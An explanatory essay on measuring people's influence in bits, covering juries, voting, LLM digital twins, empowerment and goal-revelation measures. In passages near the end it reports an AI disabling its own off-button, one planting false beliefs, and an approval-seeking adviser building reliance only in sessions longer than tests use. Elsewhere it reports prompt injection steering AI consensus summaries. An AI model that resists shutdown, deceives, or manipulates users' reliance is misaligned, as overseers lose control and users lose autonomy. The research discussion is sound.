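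Suppose a fund wants to reward everyone whose software Ethereum depends on. It has a million questions to answer, such as what percentage of the credit for one program belongs to another program it uses. Anyone may submit a list of a million answers, and most competitors would use AI to produce one. A jury then carefully answers about 100 of the questions, chosen at random. The fund finds the weighted blend of lists that best fits the jury's answers and uses it to answer all million questions. *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, a post by the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, compares the jury to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and manages only 100.

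In this small example there are two lists and the jury answers three questions out of four.

| Question | List A | List B | Jury | Three parts A, one part B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 14% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 24% | 25% |
| 4 | 5% | 9% | not asked | 6% |

The blend in the last column has the smallest total squared error on the first three questions, so the fund uses its answer of 6% for the fourth. If the jury had considered question 4, it might have answered 40%. No blend could produce that answer, because every weighted average of 5% and 9% lies between them. The jury can only choose among blends of the existing lists, as voters can only choose among the options an agenda setter gives them. Open entry weakens this limit, since anyone who thinks all the existing lists are wrong can submit another and be rewarded if the jury agrees.

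If each answer is a whole percentage, 100 answers carry at most about 670 bits, while a million answers take up 6.7 million bits. This is amplification in Ashby's sense, with the competitors supplying the remaining bits.

The jury's ability to judge a list depends on the size of its sample and hardly at all on the total number of questions. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and a list is right on 90% of them, it will usually score between 84 and 96 on a random 100. The jury can therefore tell it from a list that is right 70% of the time but not from one that is right 88% of the time. Errors on rare questions are harder to detect. If one question in a thousand concerns a small minority, there is a 90% chance that the jury sees no such question, in which case a list that gets all of them wrong loses nothing.

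### What the jurors did

The Ethereum community tried the method under the name "deep funding". Jurors saw two software projects at a time and said which was more valuable to Ethereum and by what factor. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) covers 611 of these comparisons, made by 51 jurors between December 2024 and March 2025. When two jurors judged the same pair, they agreed on the winner 63% of the time for Ethereum's core projects, which are of similar quality, and 89% of the time for the more varied software that those projects rely on.

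These agreement rates come from only 88 pairs, but they allow a rough count of the jury's bits. If every pair has a right answer and jurors make mistakes independently, 63% agreement means that each juror is right about 76% of the time and supplies 0.2 bits per comparison. At 89% agreement, each is right about 94% of the time and supplies 0.68 bits. The 611 choices would then hold at most about 220 bits, which is the few hundred that Buterin had in mind. The jurors' estimates of how many times more valuable one option was than the other would add some bits to this total.

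Jurors who took longer didn't give noticeably better answers, as far as kronosapiens could tell, which is awkward for a proposal that relies on careful thought. The typical juror spent 2.8 minutes on a pair of core projects and 1.3 minutes on a pair of the others. These times are unreliable, however, because kronosapiens inferred them from the gaps between votes. Agreement between jurors also doesn't prove that either is right.

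Thirty competitors entered the first contest to predict the jury's judgements, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Drips' payout page, *Ethereum Deep Funding*, shows that the organisers divided the money using the winning list alone. Choosing one list from 30 takes 4.9 bits, but the jury's influence was larger than that because competitors could see about 400 of the jury's comparisons while preparing their lists. The organisers also ran a betting market on the jury's verdicts. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss, so the jurors were somewhat predictable.

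*Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of a later version of the jurors' website, lists what went wrong in the first trial. Jurors typically said that one project was five times as valuable as the other, but the ratios that best reconciled all their answers were typically only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it, and as a result Solidity's share came to about a quarter of all the money. Nobody knows whether the juror intended this. When a system takes in only a few answers, each one has a large effect on the result, and there are few others to correct a mistake.

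The new website gave jurors a summary of each project and a recommendation, both written by AI. Jurors welcomed the summaries, but the recommendations make it harder to tell whose judgement the fund is collecting. The developer had told the AI model to depart from an existing ranking less than 10% of the time. A juror who accepts every recommendation adds no information to that ranking, even after thinking for a long time. Only about 20 people completed the process in three months, even after Buterin publicised it, and the developer concluded that the main obstacle was motivation.

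In the later contest, competitors could learn the jury's answers. One entrant reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that they matched the jury's published weights almost perfectly, and that changing the weights they gave to projects the jury hadn't judged didn't affect the score. So a list can match every answer the jury has given and still be arbitrary for all other projects. Buterin's design avoids this only if the questions stay secret until the lists are submitted.

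### The bits that the receiver lacks

How much input people need to supply depends on what the receiver already knows about them. Conditional entropy measures this. It is the average number of bits still needed to say what X is, for someone who already knows Y:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

Here X is what a person wants, Y is everything the receiver knows about them, and I(X;Y) is their mutual information. If a waiter knows that a regular customer orders tea nine times in ten and coffee otherwise, the customer's order supplies only 0.47 bits, compared with one bit from a stranger who is equally likely to order either.

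The same calculation applies to an AI model that predicts people's answers. The table assumes yes-or-no questions that divide opinion evenly, and a model that is equally sure of every prediction.

| Predictions that are right | Bits still needed per answer | Bits still needed for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 88 |
| 77% | 0.78 | 78 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8 |

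A model that is right 90% of the time on 100 yes-or-no questions still leaves about 47 of the 100 bits for the person to supply. The person can supply fewer if the model's confidence shows which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose the model is certain and correct on 80 of the questions and has even odds on the other 20, so it is still right 90% of the time. The person then needs to answer only those 20, which takes 20 bits.

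So Tang and Buterin could both be right about different receivers. A ministry that knows little about its citizens needs a wide channel, whereas a system that could predict nearly all of their answers would need only a few bits. *Leverage Laws* applies the same reasoning to people who give tasks to AI agents. The more context a person and an agent share, the less the person has to explain, but some explanation is always needed because each task contains something new. The paper suggests conditional entropy as one way to measure how much the person still has to explain. It adds that people who don't supply this information at the start must do so later, by answering the agent's questions or correcting its work.

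Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, studies the limit on the human side. In Cao's model, people first turn what they want into a judgement and then turn the judgement into feedback, such as a rating. The bits that get through can't exceed the capacity of the narrower stage. If the system must work out which of M equally likely things a person wants, and C bits about it arrive, then

chance of error ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

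With about 1,000 possible wishes, log₂ M is about 10, so 4 bits of feedback leave at least a 50% chance of error. With a million, the chance is at least 75%. Cao regards judgement as the usual bottleneck. If so, a microphone that lets people talk to their government all day adds capacity at the wrong stage, and giving them time to think would be better.

Cao concludes that collecting more ratings can't overcome this limit while capacity stays the same. This holds in the model, where each case has its own target and the system gets one piece of feedback about it. It may not hold for stable wishes, because a person who answers ten different questions about the same wish can supply up to ten times as many bits. Buterin's method similarly relies on the assumption that a jury's judgments on 100 questions can be used to predict how it would judge the rest.

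### What one more bit does for voters

Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), worked out how much voters gain by sending more bits. In their model, each voter's values for the options add up to 1. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the total value of the best option and the total value of the option the rule picks. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and higher numbers are worse.

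Suppose 1,600 voters choose among 16 options. Of these, 108 voters value all the options almost equally but slightly prefer option A. Each of the other 1,492 voters gives just over half a point to one of 14 other options and just under half a point to option B. None of those 14 options is the favourite of more than 107 voters, so if voters name only their favourites, A wins and B gets no votes.

| What each voter sends | Bits per voter | Winner | Total value of the winner |
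|---|---|---|---|
| Their favourite | 4 | A | about 7 |
| Their favourite, and whether it is worth more than a quarter of a point | 5 | one of the 14 | about 60 |
| The rough value of every option, in five bands | 37 | B | about 750 |

With the fifth bit, the count can give less weight to A's lukewarm supporters, and the result is about nine times as good. In general, Mandal and colleagues show that this one extra bit reduces the worst-case loss from about m² to about m^1.5, where m is the number of options. The banded ballot is guaranteed to keep the loss within a fixed factor, however many options there are.

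Which bits voters send matters as well as how many. Ranking all 16 options takes 44 bits, more than the banded ballot. But with a deterministic counting rule, the worst-case result from rankings is at most a constant factor better than when voters only name a favourite. Rankings omit how much more a voter likes one option than the next, which is the information the count needs most.

Mandal, Shah and Woodruff's *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (2020) shows that, with m options, keeping the loss to a factor of d takes about m/d bits per voter if everyone answers a question fixed in advance. If the organisers draw the question at random from a suitable set, about m/d³ bits are enough. With 1,000 options and a tenfold loss, the first method takes roughly a hundred bits per voter and the second takes a handful. These figures ignore logarithmic factors.

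Organisers can collect even fewer bits by drawing voters at random. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) describes a rule called Random Referee for cases where voters and options are like points on a map and each voter wants the winner to be as close as possible. Two randomly drawn voters name their favourites, and a third chooses between them. With 16 options, the whole decision takes 9 bits, and the average loss stays within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, however large the population. Without randomness, the number of bits needed grows with the population. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that a non-random rule needs at least 500,000 bits from a million voters to keep the loss within a factor of three.

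These results support both a small jury and Buterin's random choice of questions, but they are guarantees about averages over many draws. A country that lets three citizens settle a constitutional question could draw three very unusual citizens, and it may have no chance to draw again.

### How well models guess what people want

A model that predicts one person's answers from information about them is often called a digital twin. People don't always give the same answer twice, so a twin's accuracy should be compared with how often people match their own earlier answers. In a dataset called Twin-2K-500, more than 2,000 Americans answered 500 questions each, and some of the questions were repeated later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that models predicted about 72% of the repeated answers, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. It also reports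 an earlier experiment in which models based on long interviews reached 83% of people's own consistency on a general social survey, compared with 74% for models given only demographic details.

Newer work has raised these figures only a little. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which used the same dataset and counted only exact matches, raised accuracy from about 57% to 62% by learning which past answers matter for which questions. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) sorted each person's answers into background, way of deciding, and preferences, which raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over giving the model the raw answers. Most of the gain came from the section on preferences, and the section on how people decide added almost nothing.

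*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others correctly 70% to 77% of the time, better than a rule that assumed people always prefer the policies of their own side's candidate. By the table above, a model this accurate saves a citizen at most about a fifth of the bits, unless it can also identify its doubtful guesses. The models were more accurate for younger, liberal and college-educated people, so a government that relied on them would misread some groups more often than others. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

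In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twins capture what sets one person apart from another. They rebuilt 12 behavioural experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. In one, rewording the same options changed people's choices, and it changed the twins' choices by a similar amount. But the correlation between how far a person departed from the average and how far their twin did was 0.003. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. If the quantities follow bell curves, a correlation that small provides less than a thousandth of a bit about each person.

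Wang and colleagues then tested the views that Democrats and Republicans hold about each other, a more favourable subject because knowing someone's party should help. GPT-5.4 did best, with a correlation of 0.222, or about 0.04 bits. Newer models from each of three developers came closer to the human averages than older ones, but their predictions for individuals improved less reliably and in one case got slightly worse.

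Averages can therefore hide how little information a model has about a person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached the same conclusion about personality tests, on which most models' answers stayed close to what is typical of people in general. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) found that predictions were best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on subjective matters and rare opinions. Rare opinions carry the most information by Shannon's measure, so the predictions are worst where the person's own answer is most needed.

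A modest number of real answers and a model may be enough for decisions that depend on the average. Gudiño-Rosero found that adding a model's predictions to a sample of citizens estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone. But when a decision concerns a particular person, or a minority with unusual wishes, current models do little to reduce how much people need to say for themselves.

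Richer input brings a new danger, because free text, unlike a ballot paper, can contain instructions to the AI that summarises it. In a thesis, Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using opinions from a British consultation, to see how hidden instructions could push an AI-written consensus statement towards one side. The defences tested included screening the text and training the model to resist.

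### A guess is not a decision

Suppose a landlord wants to demolish a block of flats and needs every tenant's signature. A model predicts with 95% confidence that a certain tenant will agree. Her answer then carries only 0.29 bits, and if the model were 99.9% sure, it would carry about 0.01. With perfect prediction it would carry nothing, and a planner who cared only about conditional entropy would stop asking her, which would take away her power to refuse. The landlord has a reason to offer her decent terms only because she can refuse them, just as Congress writes bills with the president's veto in mind. Once she can no longer refuse, the landlord can ignore even an accurate forecast of her wishes.

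A forecast also uses only what the tenant has revealed so far. By the data processing inequality, it can't contain anything that has occurred to her since, such as a change of heart after talking to a neighbour. Conditional entropy treats her wish as settled but unknown to the receiver, but people often work out what they want while they argue about it. For this reason, Schneier warns against leaving the AIs to decide and calls human deliberation crucial to a working democracy. Collins makes the related point that democracy also builds mutual respect and a common identity, which adding up separate preferences leaves out.

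An experiment with German voters shows how hard it is to say when a prediction is better than the person's own choice. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 people surveyed after the 2025 election and asked it to recommend a party to each. For a slim majority, the model chose a party closer to their stated views than the one they had supported. As advice, this could be useful to people who didn't know where the parties stood. If the model had cast the votes, it would have overruled people who may have cared about a candidate's honesty or the likely coalition. This would still have counted as an improvement on the researchers' measure of policy agreement.

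Buterin shares some of this concern. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he considers it dystopian for AI to become the government. In February 2026 he proposed personal AI agents that learn from people's past actions and vote for them in online organisations that run shared funds. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with him that too few people vote, but argues that people should cast their own votes, with cryptography to keep them secret. BeTrueCore is promoting its own voting system, though its objection doesn't depend on that system.

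One compromise is to let an agent vote and let its owner overrule it. This preserves the power to refuse, provided that people use it. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests, which suggests that many owners would stop checking. Suppose an agent casts 300 votes a year for a citizen, and 90% of them match how she would have voted. If she checks ten at random, there is a 35% chance that she finds nothing wrong, even though she would have cast about 30 of the year's votes differently.

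## Measures that include people's goals

An agent that votes for someone casts the same number of ballots whether or not they match her views, so the ballots alone don't show how often she gets what she wants. A measure of that has to refer to her goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares four measures of a person's influence, all in bits, and proves how they are related. Two of them don't refer to goals: empowerment measures how much a person's actions could change events, and directed information measures how much they do. Goal revelation measures how much an observer can learn from events about the goal the person was pursuing. Individual power measures how many goals the person could reach.

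### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single quantity that any animal or robot could try to increase, whatever its circumstances. They suggested that a bacterium benefits from more sugar, a chimpanzee from higher rank and a person from more money because each gives its owner more options. Several actions may have the same result, so counting the available actions is a poor way to measure options. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its senses register some steps later.

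If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Someone in a corridor with eight doors, five of them locked, can enter one of three rooms or stay in the corridor. That makes four results, or 2 bits. The locked doors don't add to the total because trying one leaves the person in the corridor.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because they might want to open one later. Since empowerment counts unused options, it is a fairer measure than realised information for powers that people rarely use. American presidents' decisions on bills have carried only about 0.14 bits each, but a president who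 could stop any bill has a full bit of capacity over each one.

The definition counts only effects that the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know you have this control if you never perceive the result. By the same rule, if a citizen's complaint changes a regulation but she never learns of it, the change does not count.

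Salge and colleagues call empowerment "task-independent", a deliberate choice because they wanted a measure that works for any agent. As a result, useless control counts as much as useful control. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. The flash raises the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful. Similarly, a prisoner who can arrange ten books on a shelf in any order has 21.8 bits of empowerment, while one who can only choose whether to walk out of the gate has one bit.

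### A board of toggles

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved this weakness with an example. A person wants to reach one particular room out of four, in three steps. An assistant that doesn't know which room the person wants can either make the doors work or lock them and switch on a board of seven toggles that do nothing except change position.

With the board switched on, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or wait at each step. These eight options give 3 bits per step, or 9 bits over three steps. With the doors working, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one, which makes 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore choose the board over the doors, even though the board leaves all four goals out of reach and the doors let the person reach any of them with certainty.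 Adding toggles widens the gap without limit, and a board of 1,000 would give about 30 bits over three steps.

Public bodies can do the same thing without meaning to. Suppose a town lets residents choose one of eight colours for each of 100 benches, which gives them 300 bits of capacity, but closes the hospital without asking them. Asking them only whether to close the hospital would have given them one bit.

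A defender of empowerment could reply that a researcher should count only the results that people care about, which would give the board a score of zero. But to decide which results to leave out, the researcher has to know what people's goals might be, and empowerment was supposed to work without that knowledge.

### The direction of the flow

Capacity measures how much influence people could have. To find out how much they did have, a researcher might calculate the mutual information between records of what people wanted and records of what happened. But mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can show that opinion and policy are related but not which one follows the other.

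The information theorist James Massey defined a one-way version in 1990, which Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, describe in detail. For two sequences X and Y, the directed information from X to Y is

I(X → Y) = sum over steps i of I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the number of bits that X's history so far gives about Y's current value, for someone who already knows Y's past.

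Suppose a government chooses one of two policies each day by tossing a coin, and the public adopts each policy as its own opinion the following day. Over a year the two records share 364 bits, one for each day's policy except the last, which the public hasn't yet copied. All 364 bits flow from policy to opinion. The directed information from opinion to policy is zero, because past opinions don't help predict the next toss. A pollster who saw only that the two records match almost perfectly, one day apart, might wrongly conclude that the government was very responsive to the public.

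Massey proved that the mutual information between two sequences, X and Y, equals the directed information from X to Y plus the directed information from Y's past to X. He was inspired by the engineer Hans Marko, who worked on measuring two-way communication in the 1960s and 1970s and applied his measures to the behaviour of two monkeys. Marko described a "dictator" pattern, in which one monkey produced more new information of its own and had more influence on the other.

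Opinion sometimes follows policy. *Danish Voters Flip Policy Views Instantly as Party Stances Change*, a summary of research by Martin Bisgaard and a co-author, describes a survey that questioned the same Danes five times around a party's two sudden reversals on welfare policy. The party's supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, in some cases against what they had believed before. *The causal flow between public opinion and policy* (2012), on Britain from 1973 to 2006, distinguishes three possibilities: policy may follow opinion, opinion may follow policy, or opinion may move in the opposite direction after a policy change. Breznau's *Positive Returns and Equilibrium* (2017) treats opinion and social policy as a loop in which each affects the other, and notes that earlier studies usually modelled only one direction.

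Researchers can estimate the direction of influence from data. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) used transfer entropy, a version of directed information with limited memory, to score the influence that groups of British MPs and journalists had on one another's social media activity. For example, it compared the Cabinet with the most followed journalists on the war in Ukraine.

A flow from opinion to policy doesn't prove that opinion caused the policy. Suppose fuel prices rise or fall each day by chance, and the public reacts the same day and the government a day later. Opinion then gives a full bit a day about the next day's policy, even if ministers never look at a poll. Tsur and colleagues give a version of the formula that conditions on another sequence. With this version, the flow from opinion to policy drops to zero, but only if the analyst thinks to include fuel prices.

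Directed information also misses the influence of opinions that never change. If the public has wanted free elections every year for a century and has always had them, the record of opinion has zero entropy, so the directed information from opinion to policy is zero. Yet the government might have abolished elections long ago if people had stopped caring.

### A hundred goals and two behaviours

Goal revelation is closer to what voters might want a count to measure. It is the average number of bits by which an observer's uncertainty about a person's goal falls when the observer sees what happens. If a taxi passenger is equally likely to want any of four destinations and the taxi always goes to the right one, a bystander who sees where it stops learns 2 bits about what the passenger wanted.

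The information a person's behaviour reveals about their goals can't exceed the entropy of that behaviour, however many goals there are. Suppose a voter in a referendum has one of a hundred equally likely goals, fifty of which lead to a yes and fifty to a no. An observer begins with log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, of uncertainty about the goal. A yes rules out fifty goals and leaves 5.64 bits, so the vote reveals one bit. No analysis of the ballot can reveal more, because a goal affects events only through what the person does, and two voters with different goals who both tick "yes" leave identical ballots. If ninety of the goals lead to a yes and ten to a no, the vote reveals only 0.47 bits on average.

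Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide the bits that remain hidden into those hidden by aliasing, where different goals lead to the same behaviour, and those hidden by ambiguity, where different behaviours look the same afterwards. If clerks misread one ballot in ten in the evenly split referendum, aliasing hides 5.64 bits, ambiguity hides 0.47, and the vote reveals 0.53.

Better counting machines reduce ambiguity but can't recover more than the one bit that each voter put on the ballot. Only a different ballot, or another way for voters to act on their goals, can reduce aliasing. Even a perfect count of "leave" votes in the Brexit referendum, for example, could not have shown who wanted to stay in the customs union.

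### An interface that does the opposite

A person's goal can be perfectly visible even if the person never reaches it. In another example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person wants one of two things. An interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same whichever the person wanted. The observer learns the goal when the interface succeeds and nothing when it fails, so the interface reveals 0.9 bits on average.

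If someone rewires the interface so that each request produces the other result, an observer who knows about the wiring still learns the goal nine times in ten. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person now never gets what they wanted. Similarly, a government that reliably did the opposite of each referendum result would score as well on goal revelation as one that obeyed, because its actions would reveal just as much about what voters wanted.

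People might adapt. If voters knew that the government always did the opposite, they could vote against what they wanted and get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume in their proof that people keep behaving as before, which is realistic if they don't know about the rewiring or can't agree on a response. They also cite Reddy and colleagues, who noticed that randomly reassigning the keys on a controller leaves the information from keystrokes to results unchanged. Reddy and colleagues relied on users giving noisier commands through a confusing controller, which lowers the controller's score. Adapting to a hostile government would be harder than adapting to a confusing controller, because the government could respond to what voters want instead of how they vote.

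### Individual power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) start from whether people can get what they want. They set out an early version of their approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They wanted a quantity that an AI system could try to increase without having to guess anyone's goals, because goals change and are hard to identify.

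For each goal g on a list of possible goals, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they pursued it. This is goal attainment, written C(g), and it counts for somewhat less if the goal takes longer to reach. Individual power adds up these probabilities over the list:

I = log₂ (sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of individual power, whatever ζ is. For eight goals, that is 3 bits.

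Heitzig and Potham derived this formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding a goal nobody can reach should change nothing, and a person's power over two unrelated matters should add up. Other things equal, reliable options should also be better than unreliable ones, which requires ζ to be above 1. They consider 2 a natural choice. Suppose one person can reach either of two goals with certainty, and another has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

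The formula allows for human error. Schneier complained that menus force many different wishes into a few dishes. An empowerment maximiser would solve this by making the menu as long as possible. Suppose a diner is 20 times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any particular other dish. The table shows how long menus affect her when ζ = 2.

| Dishes on the menu | Capacity if she never erred | Chance she gets the dish she wants | Individual power |
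|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 4.2 bits | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 17% | 1.5 bits |

Heitzig and Potham prove that the best menu length here is about 19 dishes. A shorter menu leaves out dishes she might want, and with a longer one she too often gets the wrong dish.

The same reasoning applies to deciding when an assistant should ask someone to confirm an order. Suppose the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, a failed confirmation sends them back to the start, and each step of delay reduces goal attainment by 1%. If the assistant acts at once, the person's goal attainment is 0.89. One confirmation raises it to 0.96. A second lowers it slightly, because it takes time and gives the person another chance to make a mistake. More questions therefore stop helping at some point, even if the person answers all of them with equal care. Anthropic's testers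 became less careful as they were asked more questions, which would make the best number of questions smaller.

In simple models, Heitzig and Potham also found that an AI trying to increase their measure of people's power would usually let people pause it. It would probably disable a button that destroyed it, though, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives. They conjecture that it might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs led them to cooperate better. A measure of people's power can therefore be useful for checking a system and still be risky as the system's only goal.

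### How the measures fit together

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that, for one person acting over a fixed period, the measures always fall in this order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

The directed information here runs from the person's actions to the course of events. The lower bound, in bits, is calculated from individual power and increases with it.

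If people usually get what they want, an observer can guess that each person wanted whatever they got. With two equally likely goals and a 90% success rate, this guess is right 90% of the time. Being right that often requires at least 0.53 bits of information about the person's goal, so events must have revealed at least that much. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend this floor to any number of goals using Fano's inequality, a standard theorem that links errors to missing information.

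Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because a goal affects events only through the person's actions. The ordinary data processing inequality doesn't cover this case, since people respond to events as they go, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a theorem by Massey for channels with feedback. Directed information can't exceed empowerment, which is the highest value directed information could take over all the ways the person might behave.

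The table compares the examples. Its entry for the interface that does the opposite assumes that the person has two possible actions and takes one step.

| Situation | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Doors respond | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 | 100% |
| Interface works | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
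| Interface does the opposite | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

The order lets a researcher draw conclusions in one direction only. If people can reach their goals, their actions must carry information about those goals, and the channel must have enough capacity to carry it. But a large capacity, or a large flow of information about goals, doesn't guarantee that anyone reaches their goals.

These examples are contrived to show the worst that can happen, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested the measures on 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 situations each. In each situation a person chose one of eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. On average the channel had a capacity of 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 bits, or 85%, became goal revelation. The guaranteed floor was 0.274 bits, a little over half of the goal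 revelation. Most of the rest of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal stayed hidden because the outcomes were noisy.

The measures were also compared on which of the 50 situations in each environment they ranked best for the person. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same situation first 57.8% of the time, and goal revelation and the floor did so 41.8% of the time, both well above the 2% expected from random picks. Even when the top situations differed, their scores were usually close. On average, the situation with the most goal revelation ranked above 98% of the others in empowerment. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

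The simulations also favour agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome was a possible goal for someone, so there were no irrelevant choices like the toggles, and no interface was rewired. Real institutions offer people many choices that don't matter to them. The 85% is therefore best read as the result when nobody has added irrelevant options.

### Measuring success from records

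The floor from attainment is hard to apply to a working system because it depends on how likely people would be to reach goals they aren't pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived another lower limit on goal revelation, the satisfaction floor, that needs only two figures from records of what happened. One is P, the share of cases in which people reached the goal they were pursuing. The other is K, the average number of goals on the list that an outcome satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. If there are N goals, all equally common, an outcome satisfies a randomly chosen goal with probability q = K/N. Then

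goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Suppose people visit a government website to renew a passport, register to vote, pay a tax bill or book a driving test. The office asks a sample of visitors what they came to do and finds that 70% succeeded. Each visit completes exactly one of the four tasks, so q is 0.25. The lower bound is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.75) = 1.04 − 0.40 = 0.64 bits, and the maximum is 2 bits.

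| People who reach their goal | Floor if each outcome satisfies one goal | Floor if each outcome satisfies two goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 |

The floor corrects for luck, which is its main advantage over the plain success rate. When each outcome satisfies two goals out of four, half of all people would succeed by chance, so a 70% success rate is much less impressive. But the top row also has positive values, because outcomes that always miss people's goals still carry information about those goals. Anyone who publishes the floor should therefore publish the success rate too.

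Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose the satisfaction floor for monitoring whether the users of an AI system are losing power. They advise against training a system to raise it, because a system rewarded for a measurement will learn to distort it. The website in the example could raise its score by steering difficult visitors away before anyone asked why they had come.

### Advice that people stop checking

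All these measures take the person's behaviour as given. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studied what happens when relying on an adviser changes that behaviour. The adviser can only talk, and the person is always free to ignore it. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route by herself.

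In Oberman's model, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance changes after each exchange:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η (eta) is how much the adviser's message builds reliance and δ (delta) is how fast reliance fades. If each message converts 1% of the remaining independence and nothing fades, reliance reaches 14% after 15 exchanges and 63% after 100.

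Oberman measures a person's power by the result she can guarantee whatever her adviser says, using plans that don't depend on the advice. If the adviser can recommend anything she might do herself, relying on the adviser more never improves the result she can guarantee and usually worsens it. Her power can fall this way even if her goals stay the same and no single message harms her.

An adviser that seeks approval may have a reason to build reliance, because people who rely on it second-guess it less and rate it higher. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance loses 0.1 points of approval now but adds 0.01 points in every later exchange, and the adviser discounts each later exchange by a further 5%. In a session of 15 exchanges, the later gains add up to at most 0.097 points, less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 exchanges they can reach 0.102, so the adviser begins to build reliance.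 A safety test that used only sessions of 15 or fewer exchanges would therefore miss this behavior.

Counting actions wouldn't reveal the change either. Suppose the person wants one of two things, equally often, and the adviser's recommendations are unrelated to which one she wants. If every message builds reliance at the 1% rate, her choices still determine the outcome, so the record contains one bit per choice throughout, even as the part of that bit that reflects her own goal shrinks.

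| Exchanges so far | Reliance | Bits per choice, from actions to outcomes | Bits per choice about her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 14% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 39% | 1 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 0.10 |

Real advisers do better than chance, so the true loss would be smaller. Good advice can also help a person reach more goals, and Oberman's accounting includes a credit for helpful advisers. But the person gets that benefit only while the adviser chooses to help.

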